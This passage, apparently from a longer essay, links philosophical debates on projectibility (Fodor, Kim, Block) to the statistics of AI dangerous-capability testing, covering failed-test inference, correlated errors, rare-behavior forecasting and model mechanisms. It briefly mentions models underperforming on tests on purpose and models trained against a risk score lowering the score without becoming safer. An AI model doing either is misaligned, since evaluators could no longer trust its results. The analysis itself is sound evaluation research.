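Fodor answered the question about pain by saying that confirmation depends on how we describe things. Even if "pain" and the list of brain states always apply to the same creatures, evidence may support a generalization stated in one vocabulary but not in the other. Fodor is right about what people are justified in believing. It is a law of nature that metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, but an engineer who has never heard of this law may test how well a wire conducts electricity and have no opinion about how well it conducts heat. Block replies that Kim needs a more objective notion of support, on which the test is evidence about both properties whether or not the engineer knows it. Kim's argument survives if such a notion exists, which Block assumes without defining the notion.

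Fodor also said the jade story was only about bad sampling. Gozzano reports this reply in *Second Order Properties* and adds an example. "All metals expand when heated" looks like a law, but copper and iron are different kinds, and every test might have happened to use copper. Gozzano argues that if this possibility made "metal" unprojectible, scientists would have to give up much of what they know. If they found they had tested only copper, they could narrow the claim or heat some iron.

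That remedy works for jade, since the geologist can go and find some nephrite, but she can't do the same for a property whose realizers nobody has fully listed. The reply also doesn't explain what made her sample bad. A sample of only African emeralds would have done no harm, so we still need to know which differences matter. In the metals example, copper and iron are different chemical kinds, yet we project claims about expansion from one to the other. Kim could answer, as he did about emeralds, that the two are alike in whatever makes metals expand. But then a difference in chemical kind blocks a projection only if it matters to the property we are projecting.

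In a passage Gozzano quotes, Fodor draws a further distinction between jade and pain. The list of jade's realizers is closed, because nothing could be jade without being jadeite or nephrite. The list for pain is open, because a silicon-based creature could feel pain even if no such creature exists. Gozzano thinks this helps Fodor, since scientists can't replace the word "pain" with a list that nobody could finish. Block thinks it strengthens Kim's argument. Block seems to be right about projection, because an endless list gives us no reason to expect unexamined pains to resemble the ones we have studied, even though it is a good reason to keep the word "pain".

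In a related argument, Kim holds that scientific kinds group things by what they can cause, and that a particular pain can cause only what the underlying brain state can cause. He concludes that pains with different realizers belong to different kinds. McClamrock objects in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993) that this shows only that *some* classification separates these pains, while Kim needs *every* classification to separate them. Astronomers, for example, group orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement and ignore their chemistry. Programmers treat a variable as one thing while the computer moves it around in memory, compresses it or writes it to disk.

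This seems a sound objection to the causal argument, but it doesn't answer the argument about projection, and McClamrock concedes that jadeite and nephrite may have no interesting causes and effects in common. His astronomical example does suggest when an abstract category will project. An astronomer can extend what she knows about orbits, though not about melting points, from a ball of rock to a ball of ice, because an orbit depends on features that the two can share. McClamrock also shows that a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee projection. A transistor's high-frequency electrical noise is irrelevant when it serves as a switch in a computer, but the noise is what matters when the same transistor is used in a radio signal generator, so projecting from the computer to the radio would be a mistake even though the component is the same.

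Neither Fodor nor McClamrock explains why different mechanisms should continue to produce the same regularities. Loewer quotes a later passage in which Fodor says that countless microscopic movements "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties", and in which Fodor admitted he did not know why. Loewer thinks Fodor is committed to laws of psychology and economics that physics does not determine, and finds this immensely implausible. If we don't know why the mechanisms examined so far have behaved alike, we also can't judge which others will behave the same way.

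### Why different mechanisms may resemble each other

Block's explanation has two parts, and the first is what he calls the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup has. The laws of nature limit how a thing that meets a given description can be made, and the limits are tighter for complicated functions. Block guesses that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think. He also suggests that there may be only two basic designs for a thinker. One applies explicit rules, as a conventional computer program does, and the other works through a large network of adjustable connections. If so, the physical systems that realize thought have some things in common.

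The other part of the explanation is that some processes make things alike. Natural selection has produced eyes more than once. Schoolchildren learn fractions in different ways but end up with much the same skill. Manufacturers make pens from many materials, but we can be confident the next pen we buy will not dissolve in ink, because nobody would design one that did.

Block does not think these processes alone would produce deep similarities. Natural selection favors an eye that works, whatever it is made of. But an eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing too much information, and few materials are transparent enough to do that. There are therefore only a few ways to make a working eye, so eyes that evolved separately may be alike in ways that selection did not favor directly. There are more ways to make a pen, so we should expect more hidden similarities among eyes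 than among pens.

Block concludes that some properties carry over from one realizer to another much better than others. He uses the term "D properties" for those that result from selection, learning or design working within natural limits. His main example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, and Shepard found that the probability of a response falls exponentially as the stimuli become less alike on a suitable scale. The pattern held for pigeons looking at colors and for people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed, from a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, that a good engineer would build a creature to respond this way. Block would therefore expect the same curve in the next evolved creature studied, and even in an artificial one.

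"Realization properties" are quirks of a particular mechanism. When some American pilots in the Second World War flew in unpressurized planes, their sinuses expanded and brought back pains from old dental work done without local anesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas that handle touch for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. Selection is unlikely to have favored either effect. A creature whose pains or sensations had a different physical basis would probably not have these quirks, unless it had inherited them from an ancestor it shared with us. Block thinks Kim is right about properties like these.

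This partly answers Kim by showing that a property can be projectible even if different mechanisms produce it, and by explaining why. But Shepard's data cover a narrow range of realizers, since pigeons and people are both vertebrates. Extending the result to artificial creatures depends on the engineering argument, and so on whether those creatures have similar needs and surroundings.

It can also be hard to tell which group a property belongs to. Block gives the example of pain's tendency to distract us, which seems useful because it makes us deal with the cause. But a person with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear would do better not to think about the ankle. Block says we usually don't know which of our traits selection favored and which are by-products, because it is so easy to invent an evolutionary story for either conclusion. He thinks natural limits make this matter less,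 because a by-product will also carry over if every workable mechanism has it. That is true, but we would have to know the limits first, and Block admits that nobody knows how strong they are or, therefore, how far Kim is wrong.

### Which property, and which realizers?

Block's account changes what we should say about jade. He doubts that millions of samples of green jadeite give us *no* reason to expect green nephrite. People call both minerals jade because they look alike, there are probably only so many ways to make a stone with that appearance, and one real resemblance makes another a little more likely. The geologist can take this into account by dropping her assumption that the two questions are independent. Suppose she thinks that if jadeite is green, nephrite has a 60% chance of being green. Once she is sure about jadeite, her confidence about nephrite rises from 50% to 60%:

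P(nephrite is green | the samples) ≈ P(nephrite is green | jadeite is green) = 0.6.

It then stays there, because more jadeite samples can only make her surer about jadeite. How much of that knowledge carries over to the other mineral depends on how strongly the two are connected, and she can't learn this by examining only one of them. Kim's original argument is the special case in which there is no connection. Block is probably right that there is always some connection, but a very weak one would be little use to anyone who has to act on the prediction.

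The strength of the connection also depends on the property. Block discusses two sleeping drugs, secobarbital and diazepam, which have different chemical structures and cause sleep in different ways. Suppose a laboratory has tested only secobarbital and found that it causes cancer. If the cancer comes from something in the secobarbital molecule, the results are no reason to worry about diazepam. But if artificial sleep itself causes cancer, which Block thinks is at least imaginable, diazepam is dangerous too. "Drug that causes sleep" would then be a good category for predicting cancer, but might be a bad one for predicting how the liver breaks the drug down.

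Block therefore rejects the question of whether pain, or jade, is a kind. Being a kind is relative to the property we want to project, and it comes in degrees. Perception is a good kind for predicting how a creature will generalize from one stimulus to another, but a poor one for predicting where an amputee will feel a touch. The long list of physical states that can produce perception is also a better kind for some predictions than for others, so we need not choose between accepting both as kinds and rejecting both.

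Even "grue" can be projectible when it is paired with the right predicate. An "emerire" is defined as an emerald discovered before the cutoff date used to define "grue", or a sapphire not discovered before then. "All emerires are grue" is arguably a reasonable projection, since it amounts to expecting green emeralds before the date and blue sapphires after it. Block takes this as a reason to call whole hypotheses projectible, rather than single properties.

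His account also separates prediction from causation, which Kim had linked through the idea of a law. We can predict much about the next pen from the pens we have seen because designers keep combining the same features, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything.

None of this gives us a test we can apply without already knowing something about the subject. Block admits that we may be unable to say what a real resemblance is without using the idea of projectibility, and Fodor says much the same about kinds and laws. In practice, we judge a projection by what we know about why the observed cases turned out as they did. A chemist can explain why a mineral's color should or should not depend on its structure. Someone with a long run of similar results but no explanation for them is in the same position as the observers in Kim's story before they went back through their records.

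We should then ask which property we are projecting, and across which realizers, rather than just whether a category is projectible. The same applies when we project a run of failures, where the property is failure at a task and the realizers include every means of doing the task, even those no one has observed.

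## How much can a finite number of failed attempts show?

Developers rarely know exactly why a model fails a task. They usually just have a count, such as 300 attempts with no successes. The count has an exact meaning if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, like repeated rolls of one die.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task with probability *p* each time it tries. It will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the success rate at which this probability is only 5%:

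p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

At any higher rate, a run of n failures would be even less likely. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

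A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts will fail all 300 tests 22% of the time, but it will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 99% of the time:

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, and 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

How much this matters depends on how much time and effort each attempt takes. The model needs 200 attempts on average for one success. That is no obstacle to a hacker whose software tries each exploit automatically, but it would stop most people if every attempt took weeks in a laboratory.

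### From a failed test to a probability

The rule of three limits how often a model succeeds. It doesn't give the probability that the model is capable, which also depends on how likely this was before the test. The other number needed is the test's sensitivity *s*, the probability that a model which has the capability will show it. If π is the prior probability that the model is capable, and models without the capability always fail, then by Bayes' theorem:

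P(capable | failed) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)].

If 20 of 100 models are capable and a test has a sensitivity of 0.8, the test detects 16 of the capable models and misses 4. The 80 incapable models also fail, so 4 of the 84 models that fail are capable, or 4.8%. If the sensitivity is only 0.5, the test misses 10 capable models, so 10 of the 90 models that fail are capable, or 11%.

| Probability of capability before the test | After failure, s = 0.5 | After failure, s = 0.8 | After failure, s = 0.95 |
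|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |

The same failed test can therefore be enough to show that a small, old model lacks a capability, yet leave a lot of doubt about a new model that experts expect to be near the threshold.

Under ideal conditions, a test of n attempts has a sensitivity of s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. For a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, 300 attempts have a sensitivity of 0.78. For one that succeeds 5% of the time, the sensitivity is almost exactly 1. A developer therefore has to decide how often a model must succeed to count as capable before calculating the test's sensitivity. In practice the sensitivity may be much lower than the formula gives, because testers may not bring out the model's full ability or the model may underperform on purpose.

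*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against reporting only the 95% bound, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Reporting only the bound avoids the judgment involved in choosing a prior, but a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. For example, someone who saw no successes in 300 attempts and mistook the 1% bound for an estimate would expect ten successes in the next 1,000.

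### Lessons from aircraft software

Reliability engineers have long faced the same statistical problem in deciding how far to trust a system that has not failed yet. The rare event is a malfunction for them and a successful attack for a capability tester. American aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this demand is not absurd, since it amounts to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

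Their question was whether anyone could show that a program meets this standard. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini model this ignorance in a particular way and find that

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer with little prior knowledge of a program watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion. More informed observers can start with a stronger belief in the program, but then their conclusion depends mostly on that belief rather than on the test. In one example, an observer who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million more has to believe the odds are roughly even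 before testing starts.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

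The same reasoning applies to attempts at a task. If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, then after n failures the next m attempts will all fail with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 failures, this is about 50% for the next 300 attempts and 1% for the next 30,000. However, the calculation gives no weight to the possibility that the success rate is exactly zero, which is very close to what a developer claims in an inability argument. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 models had a success rate of zero. A developer can reasonably give that possibility some weight from the start, but needs a reason besides the failed tests, such as knowledge of how the model was trained or of what similar models can do.

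Engineers also hoped to get around the limits of testing with redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the output that most versions agree on. If each version makes an error once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. Under those assumptions, redundancy could establish extreme reliability with a feasible amount of testing.

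The weak point is the assumption that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason this can happen even if the teams never communicate, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version gets an input wrong, the input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to get it wrong too. Testing also cannot establish that shared errors are rare enough. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failures.

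Developers face the same problem when two teams test a model and both report failure. Suppose half of all capable models show their ability in every test, and the other half, which are harder to work with, show it in 60% of tests. Each team's tests then have an average sensitivity of 0.8. If the teams' misses were independent, both would miss a capable model 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But both miss it 8% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), because a model that one team misses is more likely to be one of the difficult ones.

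### Errors that every test shares

Some errors affect all the tests at once. Every team might use the same software, which cuts the model off before it can finish, or the same grading program, which rejects correct answers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an error like this, and that it makes every capable model fail. Otherwise, the tests are independent and each has a sensitivity of 0.8. A capable model will then fail all *k* tests with probability

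0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ᵏ.

However large k is, this never falls below 0.1. Starting again from a 20% prior, the probability that the model is capable falls as follows:

| Failed tests | If the tests share no error | With a 10% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 2.4% |

The limit is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. The figure almost reaches this limit after three tests, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it any lower than 2.4%, which may be far too high if the harm would be catastrophic.

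It is pessimistic to assume that a shared error hides the ability completely. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of pessimism when nobody knows what will happen if an assumption is false. The engineer estimates the probability that the assumption holds and supposes the worst if it doesn't. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise starts from the point that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so an expert's doubt about the claim has to count as well as the number in it.

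In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had let engineers simulate very extensive testing, which increased concern about whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can establish depends on the system and the evidence, correcting readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000.

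In a capability test, the developer can lower this floor by looking for the shared error. A skilled person, or another model known to be capable, could attempt the tasks with the same software and grading. If they succeed, the tests can at least be passed. Suppose this reduces the chance of a shared error from 10% to 2%. The floor then drops from 2.4% to 0.5%, which a thousand more tests of the original kind could not have done.

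### How real tests differ from the ideal

Capability testers choose tasks that are safe, easy to score and quick to run, so even with perfect equipment, their tasks are not a random sample of what people will try after release. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and say engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

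OpenAI has tried to solve this problem for everyday behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. Their estimates of how often the new model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, though sometimes by nearly 10. But the method cannot reliably detect behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a serious attempt at a major cyberattack may well be rarer than that. Past conversations also can't include what people will try once they learn the new model is better.

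The choice of prompts can greatly affect the result. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. The probability for a given model varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading their figures as rates in deployment. A claim that a model succeeds "less than 1% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and prompts.

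Attempts are also correlated. In the running example, the developer tests the model on the ten hardest exercises under six combinations of prompts and tools, for a total of sixty attempts. With no successes, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.9%. But if the model can't solve an exercise under one combination, it will often fail under the other five for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the combination never matters, the sixty attempts count as only ten, and the bound is 26%. Repeating an exercise helps show whether the model could ever solve that exercise, but it provides little evidence about other targets.

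The bound is also only on the average success rate over inputs, and attackers don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model produce a working exploit every time. A tester who draws 300 prompts at random has a 99.7% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it by search, or reads about it online, will succeed on every attempt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows that rare results do cluster in this way. It studies models that get almost everything right on easy benchmarks, and finds that their few mistakes follow systematic patterns instead of being spread evenly over the questions. A tester can find these mistakes more easily by concentrating on the kinds of question where they cluster, but an attacker can search for rare successes in the same way.

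### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

The rule of three counts only successes and failures, so it ignores how close the model came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to predict behavior that never occurred in testing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even a prompt that it normally refuses has some probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability. It can be one in a million, far too low to detect with a few samples, but testers with access to the model's internal probabilities can sometimes calculate it directly.

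The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest of these probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and write S(ψ) for the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Among the most dangerous prompts, the relation is often close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to rarer prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A developer that had seen no harmful answers in testing would have good reason to expect some after release.

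Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

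Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but doesn't count other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many complete answers and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when some prompt would produce the information more often than not.

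These are good results for such small samples, but they depend on conditions that often don't hold for an inability argument. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts after release, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The largest extrapolation was to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test set, while a popular model may receive billions. It is also hard to check with ten points whether a straight line is the right choice. Statisticians describe the shape of a tail with a number that is zero for a straight line and positive if extreme scores are more common than the line implies. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives a standard formula for the error in estimating this number. With ten scores, the standard error is about 0.3, so a considerably more dangerous tail could easily be mistaken for a straight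 one.

A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model requires. The method alters the model's internal states so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered model, and corrects for how much less likely the original was to give each answer. The paper also shows how little a single answer reveals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

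Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst results on unseen requests accurately, but under easy conditions. They had 25 rewordings of each request and randomly assigned 30% to testing and 70% to stand in for deployment. The unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set, and nearly all of it would have been rewordings of requests that also had rewordings in the test set.

Both papers mainly study whether a model will give an answer it was trained to withhold. Inability is harder to forecast with their methods. If a model never completes an attack and testers can only count successes, every estimated probability is zero and there are no points to fit a line to. The method of Angell and colleagues needs an altered model that succeeds, and a developer with such a model would already know that the ability exists. Testers could instead score partial progress, such as the number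 of steps completed, but they would have to assume that progress on the early steps predicts success on the last one.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and tried to predict the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million is of this kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, and the line fitted to it will then describe only the common kinds. Ten billion prompts after release will contain about a hundred of the rare kind.

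Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training required examples of the rare prompts, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. They also observe that a forecaster who sees only common inputs cannot predict a model's scores on rare inputs if the two are only weakly related. The geologist with her jadeite samples had the same problem, and a better statistical method would not have told her the color of nephrite.

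## If the same task can be done in different ways, what does a failed test rule out?

Seeing a model break into a company's network by any route shows that it can, but testers have to rule out every route to show that it can't. They face the same difficulty with prompts and tools, but they at least know which ones they tried. They often don't know which routes a test covered, and possibly nobody has a full list of them.

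Routes can differ in strategy or in mechanism. A model might get into the network by finding a new flaw in the software, by recognizing an old one, or by writing an email that persuades an employee to reveal a password. Two models that both find new flaws might do so through different internal computations. Kim's point about jade applies in either case, since many failures by one route may provide no evidence about another.

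A failed test can still rule out every route if each one would have led to a pass. For example, if a model with any of ten mechanisms for finding software flaws would pass the test, then a model that fails has none of them. But the failure doesn't rule out a route that works for the attack and not for the test.

### When does failing a proxy task rule out the harm?

Barnett and Thiergart state that failing a proxy task rules out the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A single unanticipated way to cause the harm without succeeding at the proxy is enough to invalidate the argument. They worry especially about autonomous AI systems, which might cause harm in ways humans would not and that don't require competence at the proxy tasks.

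A test that gives good evidence of danger has to meet the opposite condition, that success at the proxy is *sufficient* for the harm. The same test rarely gives good evidence of both danger and inability. Suppose a model has to predict what a ten-line program will print in one test, and take over a simulated company network without help in another. Almost any software attack requires some ability to read code, so failing the first test is strong evidence that the model can't carry one out, but passing it is no cause for alarm. Taking over the simulated network would be alarming, but a model might fail that test only because it mishandled one tool.

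A developer who wants good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore test it on the easiest tasks that the harm requires. But the strongest current models pass most of these tasks. The tests they still fail tend to be long and difficult, and a model can fail a long test for many reasons other than lacking an ability that an attacker needs.

Even the format of a test can change how well a model scores. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals, 36.4% in English words and 6.8% in Italian words. A tester who used only the Italian version would have concluded that most of these models could barely add.

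### A test that covers one route better than another

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models could carry out a serious attack. Of these, 150 would take route A, finding a new flaw and writing an exploit for it. The other 50 would take route B, recognizing a published flaw and adapting the known exploit. No model can use both routes. The test consists of newly written exercises with flaws nobody has seen before, so 95% of the route A models pass but only 10% of the route B models do. The 800 incapable models always fail.

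Bayes' formula works as before, except that each route has its own sensitivity:

P(capable | failed) = (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90) / (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 6.2%.

If the shares are reversed, with 50 models taking route A and 150 taking route B, the same failure leaves a probability of 14.7%.

| | Mostly route A: before | After failure | Mostly route B: before | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
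| Models with route A | 150 | 7.5 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Models with route B | 50 | 45 | 150 | 135 |
| Models with neither | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Probability of capability | 20% | 6.2% | 20% | 14.7% |

The two cases have the same test, result and prior probability of capability, and differ only in the mix of routes. A developer who had checked the test's sensitivity only on route A models would assume it was 95% for every route and put the remaining probability of capability at 1.2% in both cases. That estimate is too low by a factor of 5 in one case and 12 in the other.

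In the first case, the failed test cuts the probability of route A from 15% to 0.9%. The probability of route B rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, because ruling out most of the route A models leaves route B with a larger share of what remains. About six in seven of the remaining capable models therefore use route B. The developer has learned a lot about route A but almost nothing about route B.

Repeating the same test lowers the probability slowly. If the developer runs the test ten times in all, and the results are independent for models with the same route, ten failures bring the probability down to 2.1%. Failing the original test once and then a single test aimed at route B brings it down to 1.9%, if the second test detects 80% of route B models and 10% of route A models.

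To do this calculation for a real model, a developer has to estimate how common each route is. Records of earlier models that succeeded may show how they did it, and investigations of real attacks show what people do. Using either source means projecting from other models or from people to the model being tested, and neither covers a route that no person or model has used yet. Leaving such a route out of the calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

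### Do models with equal scores work alike?

A well-known experiment seemed to show that capable models don't all work in much the same way, which would leave testers with more mechanisms to worry about. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1; theirs had 59 hours. Networks of both designs they studied learned to place the numbers around a circle. One design then appeared to add the two angles, as a clock hand does. The other averaged the two points and worked out the answer from the slice of the circle that the midpoint fell in.

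The second method, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza, fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Every such pair has its midpoint at the center, so the midpoint doesn't determine which slice to choose. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When they left it with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three, it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got them all right.

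Later work has undone much of the contrast. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both networks follow one general plan. Each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on some circle, and the network combines several circles to find the one answer that fits them all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the pizza's flat disc of midpoints in the supposed clock as well. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They found a different shape, a doughnut, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

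Even in the original contrast, a tester would have reached the right conclusion, since both networks pass a test of modular addition. Differences in mechanism matter when they lead to different results outside the test. For example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on sentences with the subject and object swapped, where the model should recognize, for instance, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

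*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) links this spread to differences in the copies' strategies. The better copies used the grammar of the sentences, while the others did something close to comparing the words and ignoring their order. The standard test could not distinguish the two groups because both strategies usually gave the right answer on it. A tester who examined a copy from the second group and projected its failure to the other 99 would have been wrong about many of them, even though their training was almost identical.

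### Several mechanisms within one model

A single model may also handle different versions of a task differently. Researchers study this by looking for circuits, small parts of a network that can reproduce most of its behavior on a task when the rest is disabled. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tried it on other variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

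One task was to read a list and recall which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% of its performance on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues point out that a one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the 86 pairs with one-way transfer are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the 7. None of the 7 involved addition or completing a repeated sequence.

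Language models may do arithmetic in a more orderly way than researchers first thought. An earlier account held that they add with a "bag of heuristics", a loose collection of neurons that each apply a rule of thumb. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found, in a wide range of models, separate groups of neurons that compute the different digits of the answer in parallel.

Counting circuits can also exaggerate the number of mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five models copy sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. They extracted 75 circuits, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The two kinds of circuit contained different connections, which looked like specialization. But the connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared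 by most circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable parts of the network. They also trained small networks that used two mechanisms, and their method detected the difference.

Given these results, the 136 pairs look like better evidence than a count of differing connections would be, because Rai and colleagues tested whether each circuit worked on the other variant. Still, both studies used small models and tasks much simpler than a cyberattack.

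### Do models converge as they grow?

Block argued that natural limits leave only a few ways to make an eye, so eyes that evolved separately share more than their function. Something similar might happen to neural networks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the overall algorithm for a simple language task often stayed the same as models grew or trained for longer, even when its components changed. But *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits differed between model designs with around a billion parameters. It warns that if this also holds for the largest models, each will need its own analysis.

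Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a common model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the evidence was an artifact, because common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks produce more chance similarity, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, the overall convergence largely disappeared, but the representations still agreed on which items are close neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes part of the remaining disagreement between studies to their different standards of similarity, and finds that how a model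 is trained determines which standards independent copies reliably meet.

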